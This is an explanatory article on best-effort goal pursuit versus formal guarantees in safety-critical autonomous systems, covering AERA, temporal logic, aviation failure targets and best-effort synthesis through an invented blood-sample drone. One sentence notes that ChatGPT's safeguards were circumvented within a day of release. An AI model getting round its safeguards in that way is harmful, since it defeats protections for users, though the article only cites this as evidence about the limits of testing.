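# Best-effort goal pursuit in autonomous systems and the guarantees that safety-critical use requires

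## What best-effort goal pursuit is and what a guarantee adds

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works towards goals without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery drones, warehouse robots, power-grid controllers and software agents. Many autonomous systems pursue their goals on a best-effort basis, which means that the system takes the action that looks best given its knowledge, time and computing power, but nobody has shown that it will succeed. This is good enough for many jobs, such as vacuuming a home, where a missed corner does little harm.

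Safety-critical use, where a failure can kill people or destroy expensive equipment, requires more than best effort. Before the system runs, an aviation authority or a hospital wants to know what it will do, under which conditions, how certain this is, and what justifies believing it. A guarantee is a claim that includes all four. Engineers have several ways to add guarantees to a best-effort system, but these often cover only part of what the system does, and all depend on assumptions that can be false.

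### A design that accepts best effort

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) states the best-effort position unusually plainly. It describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, a design for controllers that would ultimately run robots, cars, power grids and industrial plants in surroundings nobody can fully describe in advance.

The programmer of an AERA system starts it with a few drives, which are top-level goals or constraints from which the system derives its other goals. A drive usually refers to something the system cannot observe directly, such as "keep operating successfully", so the programmer also supplies rules that connect it to something observable, for instance a reward from the owner. The system then reasons backwards from that observable goal using its models, each of which is a small rule linking a cause to an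 effect. When a goal matches the effect, the cause becomes a sub-goal, and the process repeats until it reaches a command that a motor or other device can carry out. Even if the system earns the reward, it may not satisfy the drive, because an owner may reward a machine that is operating badly.

The system never has time to make all such inferences, so a scheduler ranks them by urgency and by how likely they are to be useful. The likelihood comes from experience. A model's reliability is its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions, so a model that has been right nine times out of nine scores 9/10. A sub-goal derived through three such models gets an initial likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That figure is sensible for deciding what to compute next, but it would be a shaky forecast of success, because multiplying treats the three models'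 errors as independent and nine trials are very few. Low-priority inferences wait, and the scheduler may eventually cancel them.

The reason for building a controller this way is an assumption that Nivel and colleagues take from the AI researcher Pei Wang. Wang (2011), in *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality*, describes an intelligent system as one that does its best when its knowledge and resources are insufficient for the problems it faces. Nivel and colleagues note the closeness to Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers choose within limits of information and computation. They conclude that nobody can expect optimal behaviour from such a system, only a "best effort strategy". (In formal synthesis, the automatic construction of strategies from specifications, the same phrase has a stricter meaning: a strategy that no other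 strategy dominates.)

Two of their requirements matter for safety-critical use. The first, R1, is that the system must fulfil its mission with possibly several different priorities, and that it may postpone or discard some of its primary objectives when resources run short. A drive can be a constraint as well as a goal, so the system can apparently postpone or discard constraints too. The designers bar the system from rewriting its own motivations, but whether it fulfils a drive still depends on what it manages to work out in time. The second, R3, limits AERA to missions "for which rigorous determinism is not a requirement". A deterministic system does the same thing whenever the situation and its goals are the same, whereas an AERA system may well act differently the second time because it has learned in between. Nivel and colleagues still want it to achieve its goals consistently and reliably,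 even though its methods vary.

R3 restricts missions but does not prove that such systems can never carry a guarantee. A system whose behaviour varies can carry one if all its possible behaviours have the required property. Determinism alone is not enough, since a deterministic program can fail in exactly the same way every time. Only the drives and the fixed parts of the architecture limit an AERA system's possible behaviours in advance.

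### The same divide in networks and real-time computing

Engineers distinguished best effort from guarantees long before AERA. The internet's basic packet service is best effort, with no guarantee on loss, order or delay, whereas Asynchronous Transfer Mode, another network technology, offered a service class with a guaranteed constant rate. Real-time computing, in which results must be on time as well as correct, similarly distinguishes soft deadlines, which are a nuisance to miss, from hard ones, which may be catastrophic to miss. *Real-Time Systems* (Kopetz, 1997) gives an airline reservation computer as a soft case, because clerks can wait when heavy load slows it down. A computer controlling a fast mechanical process cannot make the process wait. For hard cases, Kopetz describes a guaranteed-response design, in which engineers specify the heaviest load and the faults that the system must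 survive, then show by analysis that it meets every deadline within those limits. If they do this perfectly, the system fails only when the actual load or faults exceed the specification. A best-effort design has no such analysis, so engineers find out during testing whether it is adequate. *Introduction to Real-Time Systems* (Puschner, 2024) uses the example of a pipe bursting in a nuclear reactor, which sets off many alarms and so produces the peak load at the worst moment. Workload tests often do not cover such rare events, and Puschner states that hard real-time systems must rest on guaranteed timeliness.

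### An invented example: the blood-sample flight

In a made-up example, an uncrewed aircraft carries blood samples between two hospitals. Its designers gave it three drives: to deliver within 30 minutes, to keep a battery reserve, and to stay clear of people. It can fly either of two routes, and its battery allows three landing attempts.

The aircraft, working on a best-effort basis, takes the route that looks better on the current forecast, tries to land, and tries again if a gust spoils the approach. It may make a reasonable choice at every point and still run out of attempts. The hospital cannot plan around such failures because nobody can say beforehand how often they will happen. If the software schedules its reasoning as AERA does, work on an urgent delivery could also displace the computation that keeps the aircraft away from people when the processor is overloaded, unless the designers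 have prevented this some other way.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee states a property, the assumptions it depends on, how strongly it holds, and the evidence for it. For example, a guarantee might state that an aircraft never comes closer to a person than the required separation, provided that the wind stays below a stated limit and the position sensor is accurate to a stated distance. It would hold in every case those conditions allow, and the evidence would be a machine-checked proof about the flight controller. "The aircraft is safe" is not yet a guarantee, because without all four parts the reader does not know what to rely on.

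*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a guarantee into nearly the same parts. In its scheme, a guarantee needs a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of acceptable effects; a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; and a verifier, which provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification is the property, the world model contains most of the assumptions, and the verifier's certificate supplies both strength and evidence. Treating strength and evidence separately is useful because someone can claim certainty based on a few test flights.

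Assumptions are easy to overlook because they may hold at first and later fail. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One could infer that it would probably fail less than once per million miles in the same conditions. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start cutting in front of them, the conditions change and the inference may no longer hold. Similarly, a proof that assumes a wind limit remains valid as mathematics when the wind exceeds that limit, but its guarantee no longer applies.

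Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts the support for the conditions behind a guarantee into four kinds. For the aircraft, these could be a mathematical proof about the controller, measurements from test flights, a recorded approval by a body with the authority to give it, and an engineering assumption backed by review or past use, such as the battery model. Tan counts only a proof as discharging a condition. The other three leave it "satisfied with stated evidence", which is weaker. An approval, for example, establishes that somebody took responsibility but doesn't affect whether the battery lasts. Most real guarantees mix these kinds of support. The proof about the controller depends on the accuracy of the position sensor, which is known from measurements, so the claim about the whole aircraft is no firmer than those measurements.

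Evidence from testing is weak when it shows only that nobody found a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

### How strong a guarantee can be

The strength of a claim can be arranged as a ladder. The table applies each rung to the drive to deliver within 30 minutes.

| Strength | The claim about the flight | Usual ground for it |
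|---|---|---|
| Certain | Every flight that the assumptions allow arrives on time | A proof that covers all cases |
| With probability 1 | Late flights are conceivable, but their total probability is zero | A proof about a probabilistic model |
| With probability at least p | The chance of arriving on time is at least, say, 0.99 | A calculation from a model with given probabilities |
| At least p, with stated confidence | The same bound, from a statistical method that gives a false bound at most, say, 5% of the time | A sample of test or operational flights |
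| Best effort only | The aircraft tries to arrive on time | The design itself |

The top two rungs, certainty and probability 1, are different. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability of getting heads at some point is 1, but an endless run of tails is still logically possible. With only three tosses, the probability of getting heads at least once is 7/8. Probability 1 without certainty typically depends on unlimited attempts, and the aircraft has three. If each attempt has some chance of failing, whatever happened before it, the probability of landing is below 1.

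How high p has to be depends on the harm. In Kopetz's example of a computer-controlled car brake, one critical failure per million cars per year, with each car driven about an hour a day, comes to one failure in 365 million hours, or roughly three per billion hours. At the next level down, the sample size limits what can be claimed. By Tan's figures, 299 independent cases without a violation are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, a violation rate of at most 1%. The gap between one in a hundred cases and three in a billion hours helps explain why people who certify brakes ask for more than a good test record.

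The ladder ranks claims about the same property under the same assumptions, and is misleading for any other comparison. Tan has a good reason for refusing to put different kinds of guarantee on a single scale: a check that gives certainty about a narrow requirement is not stronger than a statistical check of a broad one. Proof that the aircraft's software never divides by zero is on the top rung, but it gives the hospital almost no information about its samples. A calculated probability can also be worse than a measured one if its inputs were guesses.

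People also disagree about where on the ladder the word "guarantee" stops applying. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses it both for systems that are sure to meet their specification and for systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as computing effort grows. Real-time engineers are much stricter. Kopetz reserves "guaranteed response" for designs whose adequacy engineers can argue for without appeal to probability, and counts everything else as best effort. A supplier and a customer could therefore both use "guaranteed" correctly and mean quite different things, so it is safer to ask which rung of the ladder is meant.

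### Why reaching a goal is harder to guarantee than avoiding a harm

The aircraft's drives are of two sorts. Staying clear of people means that something bad never happens, which computer scientists call a safety property. Getting the samples to the hospital means that something good eventually happens, a liveness property. ("Safety" is a technical term here. Violating a safety property need not hurt anyone.)

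Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave precise definitions of safety and liveness. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. For example, once an aircraft has flown too close to someone, nothing it does afterwards undoes that. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P. For example, an aircraft with no deadline may still deliver after circling for an hour. An observer watching a run can therefore, in principle, detect any violation of a safety property at some definite moment, but can never detect a violation of a liveness property. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*,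 sum up this contrast as "always for safety, never for liveness".

Every property P combines a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because if some finite beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in S and outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. So a mixed requirement such as "stay clear of people until the samples arrive, and have them arrive" always splits into a part about harm and a part about progress.

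Separating safety from liveness is useful because, as Alpern and Schneider point out, the two need different proofs. For safety, the engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the aircraft still has room to turn away from anyone nearby". For liveness, the engineer needs a well-foundedness argument, usually based on a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease for ever. The remaining distance to the hospital is the obvious candidate, but a strong headwind can increase it, so the argument fails unless the engineer assumes a limit on the wind. The landing pad must also become free eventually. Liveness proofs tend to require favourable conditions that safety proofs do not.

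An aircraft can also meet its avoidance requirements by never taking off, since it then stays clear of people and keeps its battery reserve. Tan describes the same problem with automatic checks on AI-produced engineering work, where a gate can satisfy a limit on how often bad work gets through by letting nothing through. Tan therefore limits the errors among admitted items and also requires the gate to admit a minimum share of items. For the aircraft, that would mean setting a minimum delivery rate alongside the limit on close approaches. Doing nothing is an option only on the ground, though, because an aircraft in the air has to keep flying or come down somewhere, and must work continuously to avoid people.

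The 30-minute deadline changes how the requirement is classified. "Eventually" puts no limit on the wait, but Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, observe that designers tend to read it as if it did, and that a liveness property is often of no practical use unless someone can bound the wait. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, showed that a requirement for something good to happen within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, because time keeps moving. If the samples have not arrived within 30 minutes, the requirement fails at that moment and no later delivery can repair it.

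That makes lateness easy to detect, but it does not make delivery easier to achieve. The aircraft that stays on the ground now breaks the requirement by waiting. So the formal class of a requirement is a poor guide to how hard it will be to guarantee. The difficulty depends more on whether the system can satisfy the requirement by holding back, or only by bringing something about in a world it does not control. For the hospital's aircraft, the realistic aim is probably to place separation from people high on the ladder under stated conditions, and on-time delivery a rung or two lower and quantified.

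## Turning a goal into a requirement that can be checked

A goal such as "stay clear of people" can guide the blood-carrying aircraft, but an inspector could not check it because it doesn't specify how close is too close, whether the rule applies in a storm, or how often the aircraft may break it. To make it checkable, an engineer decides which goals take priority over others, sets the conditions of use, lists the requirement's assumptions about the world, and chooses how strong the claim should be and what number to attach to it.

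### From drives to requirements

An AERA system may postpone any of its objectives when resources run short, so the engineer starts by deciding which ones it must never postpone. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's goals into critical properties, which are conditions the system must never violate, and best-effort properties, which concern the use of resources, such as the trade-off between performance and energy. Clearance from people is plainly critical. So is the battery reserve, because an aircraft with a flat battery comes down wherever it is. Delivery, the mission goal, fits neither class neatly. It matters more than saving energy, but the aircraft should abandon a delivery rather than fly close to someone.

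The next step is to define the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For this aircraft it might be the two surveyed routes, in daylight, with visibility of at least 3 km, no ice, a steady wind of at most 10 metres per second and a load of at most 2 kg. Staff can check each of these before take-off. Passenger aircraft have long had a counterpart. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a manufacturer has to consider the whole normal operating envelope in the flight manual, any changes to it in emergencies, and the turbulence, lightning and rain that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet.

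Narrowing the domain makes every later step easier but the aircraft less useful. Suppose the wind stays within the limit on 80 days in 100, and 99% of flights on those days arrive on time. If the hospital needs samples equally often in all weather, only 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, of the deliveries it requests arrive on time. A contract should state both figures, since a supplier can improve the 99% simply by narrowing the domain.

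Environment assumptions describe how the world will behave during the flight, which staff cannot settle before take-off. The aircraft's requirements might depend on the position sensor being accurate to within 2 metres, people on the ground moving no faster than 8 metres per second, gusts staying below 15 metres per second, and the landing pad becoming free within two minutes of arrival. Each assumption needs evidence and someone responsible for noticing when it stops being true.

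The engineer can now write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. A formula is true or false of a whole run, here one flight:

- "always p" means that p is true at every moment
- "eventually p" means that p is true at some moment
- "within 30 min p" means that this moment comes no more than 30 minutes after take-off
- "p until q" means that q becomes true at some moment and p is true at every moment before it

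Logicians write G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The arrow in the table below means "implies". The aircraft and the numbers are invented.

| Drive | In plain words | In temporal logic | Probability bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of people | In the air, the aircraft never comes within 30 m of anyone | always (in the air → nearest person at least 30 m away) | At most 2 violations per million flight hours |
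| Keep a battery reserve | Below 20% charge, the aircraft makes for the nearest safe landing site | always (in the air and charge below 20% → heading for nearest safe site) | False on at most 1 flight in 10,000 |
| Deliver within 30 minutes | The samples reach the other hospital within 30 minutes of take-off | within 30 min (delivered) | True on at least 99% of flights |

The clearance requirement is stronger than the delivery requirement, although both include a number. The engineers would aim to prove that the controller never breaks the 30 m limit while the assumptions hold. The bound on violations covers cases outside the proof, such as a faulty sensor.

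Writing the formulas also reveals decisions that nobody has made. The obvious translation of the battery drive, "always at least 20% charge", would forbid the aircraft to use its reserve in the emergencies the reserve is meant for. The clearance formula requires someone to decide whether a person indoors, under the flight path, counts as a person within 30 m.

Engineers usually attach assumptions to a requirement with an "if" statement: if the assumptions hold, then so does the requirement. In logic, such a statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose gusts stay below the limit on only half of all flights, and 98% of those flights arrive on time. The "if" statement is then true on 99% of flights (the 50% with strong gusts, plus the 49% that were calm and punctual), even though the aircraft missed its target in the conditions its designers chose. The bound should therefore apply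 only to flights on which the assumptions held. A planning program that accepts any way of satisfying the formula may also break an assumption when that is easier than meeting the requirement, for example by routing the aircraft beside a tower block that obstructs the satellite signal. Engineers therefore have to choose assumptions that the aircraft cannot make false, or forbid it to make them false.

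*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) combines collision avoidance and delivery in a single formula. In its example, a delivery drone shares a neighbourhood with a ground robot and must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection. The drone's mission is "no crash until goal", where a crash means landing in the same place as the robot. The researchers used Storm, a program that calculates the probability of satisfying such formulas, to find the drone's best policy. If losing and regaining the connection are equally likely, that policy succeeds at least about 93% of the time. The formula has no deadline, and it stops applying once the drone reaches the goal, so it does not cover a crash on the way home.

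### Where numerical targets come from

The best-known target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's guidance for large passenger and cargo aircraft ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less |
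| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. It attributed about a tenth of them to the aircraft's own systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking that total directly was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

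The billion-hour figure therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic system failure about once every 10 million hours. The figure is derived from an old accident rate and two round-number estimates, and the FAA defends it mainly by its record in service. The FAA does not treat the values as goals for accident rates. It also does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, whatever its probability. A supplier who offers 10⁻⁹ without the rest of this scheme is offering much less than an airliner's manufacturer does.

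The European regulator plans to apply the same figure to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A small aircraft carrying only blood is a different case, so its engineers should probably derive their own figure. If the hospital and the regulator accept one serious injury per 10 million flight hours, and one close approach in 20 would injure someone, the limit on close approaches is 20 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or 2 per million flight hours, as in the requirements above. Anyone who disagrees with that limit can dispute either the accepted injury rate or the fraction of close approaches that would injure someone.

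Industrial machinery and chemical plants generally use a different scale. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises. It grades each function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A function in low-demand mode has to act no more than once a year, and its measure is the probability that it fails when called on. A function that acts more often, or continuously, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, gives these ranges:

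| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns have different units, so comparing them requires knowing how often the demand arises. Suppose the blood aircraft has an emergency parachute whose release electronics fail once in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 2. If the aircraft needs the parachute once in 10,000 flight hours, it falls without a parachute at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it needs the parachute once in 100 hours, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ per hour. At 1,000 flight hours a year, that would mean ten demands a year, so the low-demand column would no longer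 apply.

Keeping clear of people is a continuous function, so it belongs in the per-hour column. For a system that must work through a mission without repair, the IEC method is to divide the permitted probability of failure per mission by its length. The aircraft's limit of 2 close approaches per million hours is one per million half-hour flights. If a tenth of that limit is assigned to the avoidance electronics and the rest to gusts, motor faults and other causes, the electronics may fail on one flight in 10 million. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by half an hour gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range.

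A SIL is a target, and the standard does not specify which level a given function needs. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), makes clear that this must come from a risk analysis. The draft also keeps the existing limit on claims for a single system, which can be no better than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. It states that engineers cannot in general quantify systematic failures, such as design errors, but may treat the target as achieved if they have met all of the standard's requirements. For software, then, "SIL 3" mostly describes how carefully engineers developed it, not a measured failure rate. Voting on this edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026) entry under the same title, and the 2010 edition remains the published one.

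### How a precise requirement can still mislead

An overall success rate doesn't show how severe the failures are. If 99% of 10,000 flights succeed, the 100 failures could all be late arrivals, or they could be 99 late arrivals and one crash in a playground. The drone's 93% has this weakness because its formula treats a crash and an undelivered parcel as the same failure. Setting a separate bound for each level of severity, as the FAA's scheme does, prevents this.

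An average can also hide poor performance in less common conditions. If 95% of flights are in calm air and the rest are in strong wind, with 99.5% on time in calm air and 90% in strong wind, just over 99% of all flights are on time, but one sample in ten is late on a windy day. Under an FAA rule, an analysis should usually assign a probability of 1 to encountering a condition for which the aircraft is designed. If the domain includes a wind of 10 metres per second, the engineer therefore calculates as though that wind were blowing.

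Some assumptions cannot be checked when they are needed. Suppose each of the aircraft's three landing attempts fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three attempts fail once in 1,000 flights. If a single gusty spell tends to make all three fail, that could happen as often as once in ten flights, which is too often to meet the 99% delivery target. Before the service starts, there may be no records of gusts at the landing pad to show how closely the failures are linked. Under the FAA's guidance, engineers who cannot validate a critical assumption should build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion does not depend on it. Here it does, so they should plan for one in ten or find a more sheltered pad. Records from service may later justify a lower figure. There may never be adequate evidence for other assumptions, such as that nobody will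 deliberately jam the satellite signal, and whoever accepts the guarantee should know that.

People may also disagree about what success is. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that in many apparent failures of autonomous systems, the machine works properly by a definition of success that differs from its users'. In the blood-sample case, the designers and the laboratory would both accept the requirement "delivered within 30 minutes", but the designers may count a delivery when the aircraft touches down, while the laboratory counts it when a technician has the samples. If the flight takes 26 minutes and a porter needs ten more to fetch the box, the trip meets the requirement by the designers' definition but not by the laboratory's.

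Formal notation makes such a disagreement easier to find, because somebody has to define "delivered", but the notation cannot settle the disagreement. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods give no guidance on translating values and acceptable risk into a model. They add that these mismatches often appear only once untrained users have the system, which is one reason they want certification to continue through supervised use. The hospital should at least consult the laboratory, the porters and the people living under the route before anyone finalizes the formula.

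### The dispute over open environments

All of this assumes that someone can describe the aircraft's surroundings well enough to write the requirement. Bas Steunebrink, one of AERA's designers, doubts that. In an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, he says, "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity." He also says that designers cannot foresee which environments a system will end up in, and that it will lack the resources to act optimally. A proof about a carefully controlled setting may therefore not apply when something unforeseen happens. He would rather let a system learn in small, reversible steps, and have teachers test it in complex and unfamiliar situations while the stakes are low.

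In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) report from a series of workshops that autonomous systems work in environments without clear boundaries, which can change abruptly and may contain adversaries, and they call the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) judged it impossible at the time to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check, and found that most standards said little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. Sifakis contrasts chess, whose rules are fixed and well understood, with road traffic, whose rules change with the situation and are hard to formalize.

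Bakirtzis and colleagues agree that no one can fully specify open environments, and propose approving a system only for listed pairs of a use and a context. In the drone example, a regulator might permit flights only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 0.15. The suburban setting might already qualify, but a city might first need more signal towers or a drone with better communications equipment. Alternatively, the city could provide rooftops where the drone can land safely. They calculate that a policy then exists that succeeds whatever the connection probabilities are, because the drone crosses between roofs only when it can do so without a collision. The drone may have to wait a very long time for the robot to move, so battery charge would also have to be considered.

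The rooftops are the best argument for restriction because they remove an unknown that would otherwise have to be estimated. Steunebrink's point about resources is also much weaker here, since a requirement can specify 30 m of clearance without specifying the optimal route. His alternative needs a specification too, because teachers must decide what passing means before they can say whether a system has passed a test. They can also test the system only in situations that somebody thought of or that happened to arise.

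His point about foresight is harder to answer. A restricted domain lists the features that the people who defined it considered relevant, but other things can change while every listed condition still holds. If a builder puts up a crane beside one of the two routes, the wind, daylight, visibility and load may all be within limits, but the route's survey is out of date. The hospital can deal with this by inspecting its two fixed routes regularly and asking builders to report cranes. Nobody can keep a complete list of relevant features for a machine that must go wherever its owner sends it, so any guarantee has to be more limited.

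## Finding out whether success can be forced

A requirement can be precise and still be impossible to guarantee. Before designing a controller for the blood-carrying aircraft, it helps to know whether any way of flying would meet the requirement in every case the assumptions allow. If none would, better software cannot justify the strongest claim on the ladder, and the engineers have to change the requirement, the assumptions or the strength of the claim. A computer can work out the answer for a finite model of the task.

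### The task as a game

Formal synthesis treats the task as a game between the system and its environment. The aircraft chooses its route and decides when to try a landing. The environment, including the weather, the people below and the landing pad, determines everything else. A system strategy is a rule that gives the system's next action after every possible history of events so far. An environment strategy is the same kind of rule for the environment. One strategy from each side produces exactly one run, which either satisfies the goal or does not.

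Treating the wind as an imaginary opponent covers all cases at once, since a strategy that copes with the worst gust at every moment also copes with any milder wind. Environment assumptions limit what the opponent can do. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin permit only environment strategies that keep the assumption true whatever the system does. The system therefore cannot succeed by making an assumption false, as the planning program could when it routed the aircraft beside a tower block.

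For a system strategy σ, let Win(σ) be the set of permitted environment strategies against which σ reaches the goal. Four definitions follow:

- σ is a winning strategy if Win(σ) contains every permitted environment strategy.
- σ is a cooperative strategy if Win(σ) contains at least one.
- σ dominates another strategy τ if Win(σ) contains everything in Win(τ) and something more.
- σ is a best-effort strategy if no strategy dominates it.

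These definitions depend on keeping the assumption separate from the goal. Engineers who only want a winning strategy can combine the two and look for a strategy that always satisfies "if the assumption holds, then so does the goal", because one exists in exactly the same cases. This shortcut fails for best-effort strategies. Aminof and colleagues give the example of a droid that must load boxes at a space port, where any droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting will be dismantled. Under this rule, a strategy that loads nothing on the first step always fails. Yet some such strategies count as best-effort for the "if" statement, because they do well in an imaginary space port where the rule doesn't hold.

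### Two routes and one attempt

Suppose the blood aircraft can try either of two routes, each of which may be closed. It can detect a closure only by flying the route, and it has enough charge for only one attempt.

| Strategy | Both open | Only A open | Only B open | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly route A | Delivers | Delivers | Fails | Fails |
| Fly route B | Delivers | Fails | Delivers | Fails |
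| Stay on the ground | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

There is no winning strategy, because no strategy succeeds when both routes are closed. Each route succeeds in a case where the other fails, so neither dominates the other and both are best-effort strategies. Both dominate staying on the ground, which never delivers anything.

Suppose that route A is open 99.9% of the time and route B only 1% of the time. The table stays the same, so both strategies are still best-effort, although about 999 in 1,000 flights would arrive if they took route A and about 10 in 1,000 if they took route B. Route B remains undominated because it is sometimes the only open route, even if that happens just once in 100,000 flights (0.1% × 1%), as it would if the closures were independent.

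"Best effort" in this sense rules out giving up while success is still possible, but it does not guarantee any success rate. A supplier could truthfully say that a controller follows a best-effort strategy even if the controller always takes the 1% route.

Better information helps the aircraft more than better planning does. If the hospital tells the aircraft before take-off which routes are open, the strategy "take an open route" succeeds in three of the four cases and dominates both fixed choices. If the engineers can also justify assuming that at least one route is always open, this strategy becomes a winning strategy. Without the message, that assumption is not enough, because the aircraft may still choose a closed route.

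### How the algorithm works

To find a best-effort strategy, a program does not need to compare whole strategies with one another. It can look at one history at a time. Given a history that a strategy σ can produce, the value of the history under σ is:

- winning, if σ goes on to reach the goal against every permitted environment strategy that fits the history
- losing, if σ reaches the goal against none of them
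- pending, if σ reaches it against some but not all

The value of a history is the best that any strategy could achieve from it, with winning ranked above pending and pending above losing. Aminof and colleagues show that a strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves this value after every history it can produce.

Suppose the aircraft is approaching a rooftop pad where a gust might spoil the landing. The value is pending. Then the staff open a sheltered courtyard pad, where no gust within the assumed limit can spoil a landing, and the value becomes winning. From then on, a best-effort strategy must keep success certain, so it cannot use its last attempt on the roof, even if a landing there would probably succeed.

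De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, give a particularly clear version of the algorithm. (LTLf is temporal logic for runs that end.) In their version, a model lists the possible states, the actions that the system may take in each, and the ways the environment may respond. The program then does the following:

1. It combines the model with a record of how much of the goal the run has satisfied, so that each state includes both.
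2. It solves the game against a hostile environment. It marks the states where the goal is satisfied, then marks every state that has an action leading to a marked state whatever the environment does. It repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. The marked states form the winning region.
3. It solves the game with a helpful environment in the same way, except that an action now qualifies if at least one response leads to a marked state.
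4. It combines the two solutions. Inside the winning region, the system follows the solution for a hostile environment. Outside it, the system follows the solution for a helpful one if success is still possible, and otherwise takes any action the model allows.

If Wᵢ is the set of states marked after i rounds, the hostile game adds every state s for which

∃ action a, ∀ response r: next(s, a, r) ∈ Wᵢ.

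The helpful game replaces "for every response" (∀) with "for some response" (∃). When the assumption is a temporal-logic formula instead of a list of responses, Aminof and colleagues solve one more game to find the states from which the environment can still keep the assumption true. They then exclude moves that leave those states.

For example, the aircraft with three landing attempts has five states: "3 left", "2 left", "1 left", "0 left" and "landed". If a gust can spoil any attempt, only "landed" is marked in the hostile game, because even the last attempt may fail. In the helpful game, every state except "0 left" is marked. The flight therefore starts in a pending state, where a landing is possible but not guaranteed.

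If we also assume that gusts never spoil three attempts in a row, the last attempt must succeed, so the hostile game marks "1 left" in its first round. From "2 left", the aircraft either lands or moves to "1 left", so the second round marks "2 left", and the third marks "3 left" for the same reason. Landing is then certain, but only under that assumption, which a single long gusty spell would break.

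### When best effort conflicts with safety

The last step of the algorithm, where the system may take any allowed action, can be dangerous. Suppose the engineers write a single goal, "deliver within 30 minutes and never come within 30 m of anyone". Once 30 minutes have passed without a delivery, the goal can no longer be met, and a best-effort strategy may fly the aircraft anywhere, including close to people.

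The conflict can also arise earlier. If the only route that is still fast enough passes over a footpath, where someone might step in the way, a best-effort strategy has to take it because every other choice makes success impossible. The definition treats a late delivery and a close approach as the same failure.

The engineers can avoid this by first solving a game whose only goal is clearance. They then delete from the model every action that would make clearance impossible to guarantee, and look for a best-effort delivery strategy that uses only the remaining actions. The version by De Giacomo and colleagues suits this approach because it considers only strategies that obey the model's rules about allowed actions. It also requires at least one allowed action in every state, so the engineers must first show that the aircraft can always maintain clearance under the stated assumptions.

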